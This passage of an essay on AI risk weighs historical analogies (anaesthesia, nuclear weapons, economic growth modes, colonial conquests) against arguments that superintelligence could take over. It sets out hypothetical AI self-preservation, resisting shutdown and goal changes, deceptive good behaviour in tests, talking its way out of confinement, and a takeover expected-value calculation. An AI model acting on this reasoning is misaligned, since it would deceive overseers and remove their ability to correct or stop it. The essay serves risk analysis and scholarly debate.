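Pearce uses this history to argue about emotional suffering. Surgical pain looked like a fixed part of the human condition until people abolished it, and then they forgot the arguments in its favour. He thinks drugs and gene editing could also abolish misery in general, and that the claim that people need misery to be fully human will one day sound as quaint as Meigs's life force. He does not extend the argument to thinking machines. In *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (2026), he expects superintelligence to be "us, or at least our posthuman descendants".

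Someone could extend the argument to machines as follows. Opponents of anaesthesia predicted moral ruin and pointed to real deaths. The ruin never came, and doctors reduced the deaths a hundredfold. Superintelligence also causes moral alarm and poses real danger, so presumably people will reduce the danger and the alarm will fade.

The history does support part of this. It is good evidence that people get used to things they first call unnatural, and that a strong feeling that something is essential to human dignity can be mistaken. This weakens any objection to superintelligence that rests only on its being unnatural. But the people who worried about the hazards of anaesthesia had good reason to, and doctors had to work to reduce those hazards. Under Bartha's conditions for a good analogy, we can expect a similar result with superintelligence only if we know what allowed doctors to reduce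 the danger and whether the same causes would still be present.

One cause was that patients died one at a time. Every bottle of chloroform had the same fault, but Greener's death harmed no other patient, and doctors could still ask what had gone wrong. They could also stop using chloroform, by taking the handkerchief away in the middle of an operation or going back to ether, and one American army surgeon banned anaesthetics for the soldiers under his command. Pearce thinks that if the Queen had died, anaesthesia might have been set back a generation.

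Chloroform also had no aims. It did not adapt to get around Snow's inhalers, so improvements in dosing lasted. Doctors could misjudge the drug, but studying it did not change how it behaved.

Finally, anaesthesia left people in charge, although the patient lost control during the operation. The Presbyterian newspaper had a point about free agency, since someone under ether cannot object to what is happening. Some Victorian doctors took advantage of this to abuse women, and blamed the women's memories on the drug. Still, the surgeon was awake, other people could hold him responsible, and most patients woke up and took back control. If humanity as a whole lost control to a machine, no human would still be in charge as the surgeon was.

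### Bostrom's list of differences

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave eight reasons why superintelligence would not be just another technology:

- It might be the last invention that people ever needed to make.
- It would speed up progress in every other field, including medicine, space travel and weapons.
- It would lead to still more advanced superintelligence, through better hardware and improvements to its own code.
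- Copying it would cost almost nothing, given enough hardware.
- It might arrive suddenly. The last stage, from roughly human level to superintelligence, could take days rather than years.
- It could make plans and act on its own initiative, unlike a tool.
- Its motives need not be like a person's. It might want only to serve humanity, or only to make as many paperclips as possible.
- Its mind might work so differently that it avoided common human errors and made others that no human would.

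Bostrom concluded that people should be wary of predicting the arrival of superintelligence from the history of other breakthroughs. But some of the eight differences weaken the comparison with anaesthesia more than others. Electricity also sped up progress in many fields, and it did not take charge of anything. Cheap copying is at least as old as printing. In 1631 the king's printers in London left the word "not" out of the Bible's commandment against adultery, so copies throughout the edition read "Thou shalt commit adultery." The authorities fined the printers, and later editions restored the word, which the faulty copies had no means of preventing.

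Copying matters more when the copies can plan, because a thousand copies of a system with the wrong aim could cooperate and treat anyone trying to correct them as an obstacle. Three differences together seriously weaken the comparison with earlier inventions: the system has aims, those aims may not be what people intended, and it is better than people at achieving them. A system with only the third difference would be an extremely good tool, and people could probably overrule a system that lacked it.

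Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with its main goal. Like Vinge, he also thought it might talk its way out of confinement. He cited only slight evidence for this, an informal experiment in which a person played the machine. The experiment shows at most that one person can sometimes persuade another.

A more capable system is also harder to test in the way Snow tested ether. He could learn what a given dose did to most patients and expect it to do the same next time. *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) points out that the programmers of Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion, had to give up predicting its moves. If they could have worked out each move themselves, the machine would have played no better than they did. They could still predict that it would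 play to win, because they knew its aim. People would likewise have to rely on knowing the aims of a system that acts in the world, since they could not check every action in advance.

The list doesn't support arguments from the rise of species either. Bostrom warned in the same sentence against assuming that artificial minds would behave like human or animal ones. Butler's successor to man and Vinge's comparison with chimpanzees both draw on how animals, which have evolved to compete, treat each other. A machine might have no wish to dominate anyone. Bostrom also wasn't forecasting extinction. He ended the paper by recommending that people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

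### No second try

Wells failed to demonstrate anaesthesia in front of an audience in January 1845, and Morton succeeded in the same room 21 months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit research organisation, argues that there would be no such second try with superintelligence.

His argument concerns the first critical try, the first time people run a system capable of taking control if its aims are wrong. Before then, people can learn from their mistakes and start again, because the systems are too weak to stop them. At the critical try, a system with the wrong aims has a reason to stop people from changing them, since the change would make it less likely to achieve its current aims, and by definition it is able to stop them. People therefore can't correct the mistake and try again, so they need to know how to make such a system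 safe before they run it.

An early form of the idea appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which discusses systems that can rewrite their own goals. Yudkowsky calls an AI friendly if it benefits people and does not harm them. He wrote that if the AI stops wanting to be friendly, "you've already lost". He argued that rules restraining a system against its wishes would work only until it became clever enough to escape them, so he advised designers to build a system that would see a change for the worse in its own goals as undesirable.

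Yudkowsky also distinguished between technologies that matter only when they become common and those that matter as soon as anyone has them. Opponents of human cloning could largely succeed by keeping it rare, expensive and secretive, whereas opponents of AI would have to make sure that nobody ever built it. Anaesthesia changed surgery because thousands of doctors each chose to adopt it, but a single laboratory might make the decision about superintelligence for everyone.

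In 2001 Yudkowsky did not expect failure. He hoped to succeed without coming anywhere near the first safety margins, and he thought that working hard on friendly AI was safer than waiting. According to Bostrom, a system whose main goal is friendly would keep that goal, because becoming unfriendly would defeat it. The first success might then be as permanent as the first failure. But he says that this reasoning applies to a system with one clearly identified top goal, and that humans may not have one. The language models of 2026 may not have one either.

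Having no second try changes how much risk is acceptable. Victorian patients accepted chloroform at a risk of death of about 1 in 2,500. If every failure had killed all of humanity instead of one patient, repeated use at that rate would have been disastrous, because small risks add up unless they keep falling, as in Yampolskiy's argument. The risk of anaesthesia fell largely because people studied the deaths it caused. People would need to reduce the risk from superintelligence some other way.

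This does not show that the first try must fail. A single use at a risk of 1 in 2,500 would be a fairly good bet. Engineers also sometimes succeed when they have only one try. The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold a sunshield the size of a tennis court in space, where no repair crew could reach it, and it did. But its engineers understood the physics and had rehearsed the unfolding on the ground with the same sunshield. The main dispute is over how far anyone could rehearse superintelligence.

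Including printing and nuclear weapons helps to separate features that the comparison with anaesthesia combines. The last column of the table lists the assumptions about superintelligence in Yudkowsky's argument, because no superintelligence exists yet to observe.

| | Anaesthesia | Printing | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what it does | Doctors | Authors, printers, censors | Governments and armed forces | Possibly the system itself |
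| Aims of its own | None | None | None | Yes, and perhaps the wrong ones |
| Cost of one failure | Usually one life | A faulty edition, or harmful ideas that spread over years | From a local accident to a war that kills hundreds of millions | Possibly everyone |
| Whether people can stop it | Yes, even during an operation | They can close a press, but hardly the whole practice | Before launch, but not after | Not if it can prevent them |
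| How people learn from failure | Survivors study the deaths | Corrections, new editions, rival books | Tests, accidents and near misses, but no rehearsal of all-out war | Only from weaker systems beforehand |

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample to the idea that superintelligence would be the only invention to leave people no chance to learn from their mistakes. They have no aims and do nothing until someone uses them, yet an all-out nuclear war might leave few people able to learn from it. So an invention can threaten irreparable harm without having aims, and human control is not enough to make it safe. Humanity has avoided such a war since 1945, which proves that survival is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how likely survival was, because there has been only one run of events.

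People have shown restraint with nuclear weapons partly because those who control them also want to live. That motive would not restrain a machine that did not need people. But this difference depends on the assumptions in the last column. If a superintelligence turned out to have no aims of its own, or could not stop people from switching it off, it would be much more like a nuclear weapon, because people would still control it, though it would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands.

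### Whether correction in stages is enough

The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that companies build a series of AI models, test each one, often release it to a few users first, and correct it when something goes wrong. On this view, the failures of current systems are like the early deaths from chloroform, regrettable but instructive, and people will have had years of practice by the time anyone builds a superintelligence.

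This refutes any version of the argument in which people build a superintelligence without any earlier tries. Yudkowsky's version already allows for any number of tries before the critical one. His argument depends on whether the lessons of those tries still hold for a system that can take control. In the history of anaesthesia, the lessons of some tests carried over and those of others did not.

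Morton used ether on the spaniel, then in a tooth extraction, then in an operation on a tumour. It worked each time, and each success was good evidence about the next step because ether acts on dogs and people in much the same way. The English doctor Henry Hickman had less useful results in 1824. He made animals unconscious with carbon dioxide, amputated parts of them, and reported that they felt nothing. But he was more or less suffocating them, and the gas is unsuitable for human patients. Simpson tested chloroform on himself and his dinner guests, and they all woke up. This test was too small to rule out rare deaths, since even with a hundred guests, a drug that kills 1 in 2,500 people would have had a 96% chance of killing none of them.

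Correction in stages works only if faults show up while systems are still weak enough to correct. A rare fault may not appear in a small number of tests. Another fault may appear only once a system is strong enough to gain from it, and no amount of testing on weaker systems would reveal it directly. Good behaviour in those systems would then be as uninformative as the stillness of a patient under curare, which paralyses without relieving pain. Surgeons learned this from patients who recovered and described what had happened. People would need an equally good way to find out what a machine was aiming at.

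In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a test he called a wisdom tournament. Programmers would shut down half of the AI's mind, feed it false information, insert bugs and biases, turn off its safeguards, and see whether it still made the right moral decisions. A system that passed easily would have a large margin of safety. This is a much harsher test than watching the system behave well under normal conditions, and it would expose aims that depended on everything going right. It would be less useful against a system that knew what the programmers wanted to see and had a reason to show it to them.

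Correction in stages also takes time. Fifteen months passed between Morton's demonstration and Greener's death, and another fourteen years before Clover's apparatus. If the last stage takes days, as Bostrom thought it might, people will have no time to understand a failure before the next system is running. If the returns to capability are weak, as Thorstad expects, there could be years between stages. The case for correction in stages is therefore stronger for anyone who doubts an intelligence explosion.

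People must also act on what they find. Doctors kept using chloroform after the first deaths, although ether was generally safer, because chloroform worked faster and did not catch fire in rooms lit by candles. Simpson explained the deaths away. An AI company with a competitor close behind would have at least as strong a reason to decide that a failure was somebody else's fault, or that a quick patch had fixed it.

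The reply works best if there is no single critical try. AI systems may gain power gradually, so the first to attempt a takeover may be strong enough to do serious damage but too weak to win. The survivors would then know what had gone wrong and have strong reason to prevent another attempt. But people would get this warning only if the first system acted too early, because it misjudged its chances or could not safely wait.

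## 1998 to 2010: what farming and industry suggest about the next transition

The economist Robin Hanson treats farming and industry as the best guide to what intelligent machines would do, because each sped up the growth of the world economy by a factor of sixty or more. He sets aside ordinary inventions such as anaesthesia and printing, which changed surgery and reading but did not make the economy grow noticeably faster. From the two transitions he forecast an economy that doubles every couple of weeks, whereas people who appeal to history usually want to show that nothing drastic will happen.

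### Growth in steps

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the total output of the human economy over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so he started from estimates that the economic historian Brad DeLong had inferred from population. Before industry, most people lived near subsistence, so output was roughly proportional to population. Hanson found that three periods of exponential growth fitted the series well. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

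The last figure comes from the model and not from observation, since output was doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote. He explained the gap by saying that the world was only part of the way through a slow transition. His formula for combining an old mode *x* with a new mode *y* is

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)¹ᐟᵃ

where *a* sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. If *a* is large, total output follows whichever mode is larger and the switch is sudden, and if *a* is close to zero, the switch is very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and the older economy helped each other along.

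He assumed that the next mode would speed up growth about as much as earlier transitions had. Its doubling time would then be the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by that speedup.

| Earlier transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up | 329 weeks divided by the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 34 million years | 224,000 years | 152 | 2.2 weeks |
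| Hunting to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | 144 | 2.3 weeks |

(Hanson gives 2.1 weeks for the first row, presumably because he used unrounded inputs.) An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year, growing to about 67 million times its original size.

### Two transitions and 54 data points

The 54 data points in the series contain only two transitions from one kind of economy to another. The first row of the table concerns the size of the largest animal brains, which Hanson admits is not obviously a form of economic growth. The only data for human populations before 10,000 BC are two estimates drawn from genetic evidence. Holtz objected in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his remarks on LessWrong, that people may call these events "phase shifts" to convince themselves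 that some simple law produces them. Ege Erdil, a researcher who models economic growth, replied that nobody is entitled to assume that the present growth rate will continue forever either. Both are right, and together their points leave a very wide range of forecasts open.

The choice of curve matters even more than the small sample. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7% for the three-part model above. With the four-part curve, the same forecasting method gives a next doubling time of anything from about eighteen days to four years. The two curves fit the past almost equally well, but their forecasts differ by a factor of up to about 160. Hanson preferred the three-part model, partly because one of the four exponentials had no obvious interpretation, and his published estimates varied accordingly. In June 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*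 gave a next doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000, the abstract of Hanson's revised paper put it in days, with the proviso that history only "weakly suggests" this.

Hanson tested both curves on data that stopped at 1900. The four-part curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-part curve predicted 22-fold, mainly because it had full industrial growth arriving in 2060. The three-part curve, which produced the two-week figure, therefore did worse in the one test he ran, though its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed.

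In the full three-part model, the industrial mode overtakes the old one in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two, between 5% and 6% a year. World output grew by roughly 3% a year in the decade before. Hanson had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates, so the crossover may simply be late. But there is now less reason to believe in the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed and on which the two-week figure is based. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson started instead from the observed doubling time of fifteen years, applied speed-ups of 60 to 250, and concluded that the economy would double in a week to a month. Those numbers actually give doubling times of three weeks to three months.

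Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI, points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that the pattern could come from one continuous acceleration rather than separate modes. Hanson had tried such a curve, and it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10% and infinite output in 2004. Growth has also been roughly constant since 1900, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, which continuous acceleration would have to explain. On either reading, today's growth rate is recent, and a forecast that it will last another thousand years goes against nearly all of the record.

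### What the forecast means for people

Hanson asked what could speed up an entire economy. Even a huge improvement in mining or transport would not be enough, because each is a small part of the total. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could do most human work would affect the whole economy at once. Companies could build these machines much faster than parents can raise children, and the machines would get cheaper as computers did. Hanson expected the first ones to be emulations, computer copies of particular human brains.

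Economists who build this substitution into standard growth models usually get explosive growth too, but the result depends heavily on the assumed returns to adding machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* shows that growth eventually settles down if those returns are even slightly less than proportional, and that output accelerates towards infinity if they are more than proportional. The equation for the intelligence explosion is sensitive in the same way.

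Hanson thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people. Short people do not plot to murder tall people in their sleep, he wrote, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry, while wars happen between groups that live apart. This is a fair point about what causes wars, but short and tall people are about equally capable and need each other. Hanson expected human labour to earn only a small part of income after the transition, so the robots would not need people in the same way.

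He also used the past to argue that no single machine would dominate. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) he observed that the pioneers of each new mode had displaced others less than the pioneers of the one before. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely, farmers displaced many hunters, and Britain gained little over the rest of Western Europe by industrialising first. He concluded that there would be "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". One of his reasons was that fewer generations now fit into each doubling, which gives a leader less time to pull ahead. Hunting allowed about nine thousand human generations per doubling, and industry allows less than one. Software could reverse that trend, because a company that replaced its system every day would fit fourteen generations into a two-week doubling. His other reasons, that knowledge spreads more easily and that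 economies depend on each other more, are stronger. Even so, a reader objected that a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers, whereas anyone can see what a neighbouring farmer grows.

The series also gives little reassurance about who will be in control after the next transition. Humans stayed in control through the farming and industrial transitions only because nothing else could take over, and some humans still lost control to others, as when farmers took hunters' land.

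### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" refers to an AI system improving itself very suddenly. Both thought that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single system might go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

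Hanson opened with the example of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. Hanson argued that if any small group could become dominant by improving its own tools, this one should have, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. He concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of users, which no small team can supply.

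Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Engelbart's tools did not improve his engineers' brains, so better tools did little to produce better tool-makers. A machine that redesigned its own mind would improve the tool-maker directly. Both cases involve tools that improve tools, but he thought this similarity was too superficial to suggest that they would behave alike.

Hanson denied that he was relying on surface similarities. He argued that every comparison keeps some features and ignores others, and which ones to keep depends on the purpose. A hammer's weight matters to someone packing a toolkit, while its colour matters to someone hanging it on a wall. Economists had spent decades finding out which features matter for growth, and he preferred their concepts to ones that Yudkowsky had made up for the occasion. He wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things", because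 it is easy to invent a theory of the distant future and very hard to notice that it is wrong. He thought people should first try new ideas on cases they can check.

Yudkowsky accepted that past statistics predict better than detailed scenarios when the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, as with textbook projects. But in every case on record, the researchers had been human beings whose brains ran at the same speed. He argued that "human thought was a primary causal force in producing Moore's Law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If the engineers ran a million times faster, he would expect progress to outpace the old trend, though he did not claim to know by how much. In *The Weak Inside View*, titled after his term for loose conclusions drawn from causes, he complained that Hanson was "just extending the same graph on outward".

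On this point Yudkowsky had the better argument. A trend is only as reliable as whatever produces it, and Hanson had no explanation for why the speed-ups had been similar. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke, Hanson put the probability of a break at between a quarter and a half. Hanson also conceded a limit to his demand for tested concepts. Observers who knew only the world before humans might not have had the evidence to predict what humans would do, however careful their method.

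Hanson had the stronger case about what would follow. He too expected growth to speed up enormously, so the two did not disagree about the change in the researchers' brains. They disagreed about whether faster progress would lead to one machine taking over. Yudkowsky needed to show that improvements would stay inside the system that made them. He argued that differently built AI programs could hardly share what they had learned, and that in 2008 nobody bought ready-made knowledge for a new program. Today developers routinely start from a trained model that somebody else has released. Yudkowsky also thought AI was unlikely to rise fairly smoothly to average human ability with researchers doing most of the work, but that is much closer to what happened than a sudden leap from one laboratory. He wondered whether following trends or reasoning from deeper causes had worked better in past cases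 where the two gave different predictions, and admitted that he found it hard to think of such a case.

Hanson did no better at predicting the route to AI. He guessed that brain emulation would take two to six decades and arrive before directly programmed AI. By 2026, AI systems were doing part of AI research, and nobody had emulated a human brain. His tested concepts came from economics and were little help in predicting a technology.

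Yudkowsky made a further argument that does not depend on there being a single winner. Even if Hanson was right and improvements spread through a whole economy of AI systems, biological humans could not install them. Yudkowsky compared humanity in that economy to a country that cannot adopt any new technologies. So humans could still be displaced even if Hanson's case against a sudden takeover succeeds.

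### Which past cases count

The same dispute arose on LessWrong in 2010 with different examples. In January a member called "taw" argued in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* that belief in a coming superintelligence belongs with other beliefs in the arrival of a new world, good or evil. Prophets have predicted such worlds for thousands of years, and none has come. In February Yudkowsky replied with *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, complaining that people named a reference class and then treated the discussion as over, although their opponents could just as easily name another. Forum members came to call this exchange of competing classes "reference class tennis".

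One way to end the dispute over which past events to compare with superintelligence is to ask whether those events involved an agent that had its own aims and was better than people at achieving them, since the argument for danger relies on such an agent.

Technologies such as ploughs, vaccines and chloroform have no aims of their own. Their record is very relevant if superintelligence turns out to be a tool, but the two sides disagree about whether it would be one.

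Failed prophecies are a different kind of evidence, because they are predictions and not events. William Miller's followers expected the world to end on 22 October 1844 because of calculations from the Book of Daniel. Their disappointment is a good reason to distrust such calculations, and a fair reason to distrust anyone whose main evidence is a feeling of living at the decisive moment. It has no bearing on a mechanism that Miller never discussed. Warnings about smaller disasters have a mixed record. Engineers and journalists had warned for years that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before Katrina did so in 2005.

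The extinction of other human species did involve a more capable competitor, or something close to it. At least three other species were alive a hundred thousand years ago, including Neanderthals, Denisovans and the tiny people of Flores. All had vanished by about thirty thousand years ago, fairly soon after *Homo sapiens* spread into their territory. How far modern humans were to blame is uncertain, since the Neanderthals were few and the climate was unstable. Some Neanderthal DNA also survives in most people alive today. Like Vinge's chimpanzees, though, the Neanderthals did not design their competitors. Both species had also evolved to seek the same food and shelter, whereas a machine's goals depend on how people build it. These extinctions show that greater ability can be fatal to a neighbour, but not how often it would be if the neighbour had designed the newcomer.

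In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses colonial conquests to dispute the idea that an AI system would need an overwhelming advantage to seize power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred men, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years, although Portugal was small and far away. Kokotajlo thinks that better weapons, more experience and skilful diplomacy allowed tiny forces to exploit divisions among their opponents. Smallpox helped the Spanish in America, but the Portuguese had no such help in Asia.

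These cases support his claim that a modest lead can be enough, but they are all successes. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with some three hundred men and much the same equipment as Cortés, and only four survivors reached Mexico. A proper estimate of how often a modest lead is enough would count such failures too. Cortés also took control without wiping out the people he conquered. Most of them or their children died, chiefly of disease, but the Spanish wanted labour and tribute, and more than a million people in Mexico still speak the Aztecs' language. Conquest is therefore much better evidence about takeover than about extinction. These cases do not show whether a machine would have any comparable reason to keep people alive.

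The two classes that include a more capable agent point towards danger, while the two that look reassuring don't include one. We can't derive a probability from this, because the dangerous classes contain few cases. Those cases also differ from superintelligence, where people would choose the system's starting point and could study weaker versions first.

### Why nobody can report an extinction

Another problem with counting the times humanity has survived is that a species can only ever observe a perfect record of its own survival. Suppose people had invented twenty technologies, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all twenty would be only about 12%, but anyone alive afterwards would see twenty survivals out of twenty, just as if every invention had been harmless.

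The record may still have some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but his survival is evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, because he was far more likely to survive if they meant to. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that its inventions were fairly safe. Philosophers disagree about when this reasoning is valid, so any argument that relies on survival alone is open to dispute.

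The absence of near-extinctions is much better evidence that past technologies were safe than the absence of extinctions, because a near-extinction would have left survivors to record it. A technology that could kill everyone would probably sometimes kill half of humanity, or nine-tenths, and no invention has done so. The Black Death may have killed a third or more of Europe, but it was not a technology.

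The same check gives a different answer for encounters between human species. Of the human species alive a hundred thousand years ago, only modern humans survive, so only they can observe what happened to the others, including the Neanderthals. Their survival is no evidence that the less capable side usually survives, because they were not the less capable side.

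## From 2008: the argument that extinction is the default

Human history contains too few contests with a more capable rival to show how another would go. The best-known argument that extinction is the default therefore takes an inside view, reasoning from what a very capable system with a goal would have reason to do. Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) lays out that chapter premise by premise.

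Roughly, the argument goes as follows. A machine can be extremely capable and still have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the machine will probably do better at it if it keeps running, has more resources and is free from interference. If it is far enough ahead of its rivals, it can get these things whether or not people agree. People are made of useful matter and depend on resources that the machine could use, so they die as a side effect. Tests don't reveal the danger beforehand, because a capable machine behaves well in them for as long as that serves its goal.

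Some of these premises are about logic, and others are about how people build AI systems. The last row of the table comes mainly from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| High capability is compatible with almost any goal | Logic | A contradiction in the idea of a brilliant machine with a worthless goal |
| Most goals make survival, resources and freedom from interference useful | Mostly logic | Many goals for which these things are no help |
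| A capable system would act on this | How people build systems | Systems that could safely take useful power and leave it alone |
| One system could get far ahead of its rivals | Technology and economics | Steady progress by many developers at once |
| Good behaviour in tests would not settle a system's aims | Partly logic, partly how people build systems | Tests that a system can't recognise, or a way to read its aims directly |
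| Training does not reliably produce the aims it rewards | How people build systems | Trained aims that hold up in very different conditions |

### Any goal at any level of ability

People often expect a highly intelligent machine to be wise and kind as well. In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) attributed this to a habit of predicting other minds by imagining ourselves in their place, which people formed because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was human. The habit works fairly well on humans, whose brains all follow nearly the same plan. It may not work on AI systems, since any two designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

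In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. These skills can serve any goal, so a machine could use superhuman planning to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

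Bostrom argued that even if a superintelligence realised that counting sand was pointless, it might keep counting. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. The thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, which is the ability that would make a machine dangerous.

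Some sceptics accept this premise. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But the thesis establishes little. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy they would be to build. A pack of cards can be in any order, but a new pack comes sorted by suit because the factory packs it that way. Predicting the goals of a superintelligence similarly requires some knowledge of how people would make it.

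Yudkowsky warned against a related mistake, which he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone commits it by concluding that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city, without considering whether it would want to. He said that "AI could wipe out humanity, therefore we should not build it" is the same fallacy when made without further argument. He also advised against generalising about what "AIs" will want, because so many kinds of mind are possible. The argument that extinction is the default does need such a generalisation, which it bases on the claim that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps.

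### What almost any goal makes useful

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) called these steps "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive is therefore part of the default outcome, but careful designers may be able to remove it.

Omohundro's best-known example, which he described at a conference in March 2008, is a robot that only wants to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explained that a robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into them. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a robot reprogrammed to burn books would not play much chess. He concluded that, without very careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

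He didn't think barriers would help much, because the robot would treat them as problems to solve. If its programmers made it feel revulsion at the thought of changing its own code, it could build a second machine to run the improved code instead.

Real chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and none of them resists being switched off. They choose only among moves on the board and contain no information about the switch. So great ability isn't enough to produce these drives. A system also needs a working knowledge of the world, a wide choice of actions and a goal whose achievement depends on what happens to the system. Chess programs lack all three, but AI companies are deliberately building the first two into agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

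Omohundro also argued that a system would end up with a single consistent goal even if its designers hadn't given it one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would, at $200 a trip, pay $600 to end up where they started. A theorem in economics shows that an agent can avoid this kind of loss only by acting as if it gave every outcome a score and maximised the average score it expected. A system able to rewrite itself would find the preferences that cause such losses and fix them.

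This argument is weaker than it looks, because consistency alone doesn't make a system dangerous. Bostrom pointed out that an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit it loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and saves the effort of becoming fully consistent. The theorem also puts no limit on what the scores are for. A system that cared only about giving a good answer to the present question could be perfectly consistent and have no reason to protect itself once it had answered.

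Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is more cautious. He argued that some things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thought that software might care more about keeping its goals than about surviving, since a copy with the same goals would carry on the work just as well. He also gave cases where an agent would change its goals, for example to convince others that it would keep a promise.

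### From useful to sought

Critics including Thorstad object to the next step, from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek power". People never try to get many of the things that would be useful to them. More money would help with most human projects, but most people don't rob banks, partly because they think it's wrong and partly because it's a poor way to get most of what they want.

A simple calculation shows what the step depends on. Let *c* be the share of its goal that a system expects to achieve by cooperating with people, and *p* the chance that an attempt to seize control would succeed. Suppose that success would achieve the goal in full and that failure would achieve none of it. A system that cares about nothing else does better by making the attempt only if

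*p* > *c*.

If a system's goal is to finish a week's accounts by Friday, and cooperating gives it a 99% chance of doing so, it should attempt a takeover only if the takeover is more than 99% likely to succeed. It would be odd to be that confident of taking over the world in so little time. But if a system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and its factory lets it make only a millionth of what it could make with the whole planet, a takeover is worth attempting at any chance of success above one in a million.

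The argument is therefore strongest for goals that have no natural limit. Bostrom tried to extend it to modest goals. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to endlessly recount them and check the count. But he added that this holds only if using the extra resources has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do. A small downside, such as a slight dislike of using more than its share, would be enough to stop it.

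The critics are right that a system won't necessarily seek power just because power is useful, and that the missing premise is about which goals systems actually have. But this is less reassuring as systems get stronger, because greater ability raises *p*. If a superintelligence were almost certain to win, people could rely only on it having goals that cooperation would satisfy almost completely, or goals that ruled out seizing control whatever the gain.

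Bostrom drew a similar conclusion about systems that behave well because doing so serves their goals. He wrote that if a machine whose goal was to calculate the digits of pi could produce more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". A separate dispute is whether such a machine, once in control, might have its own reasons for letting people live.

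### Getting far enough ahead

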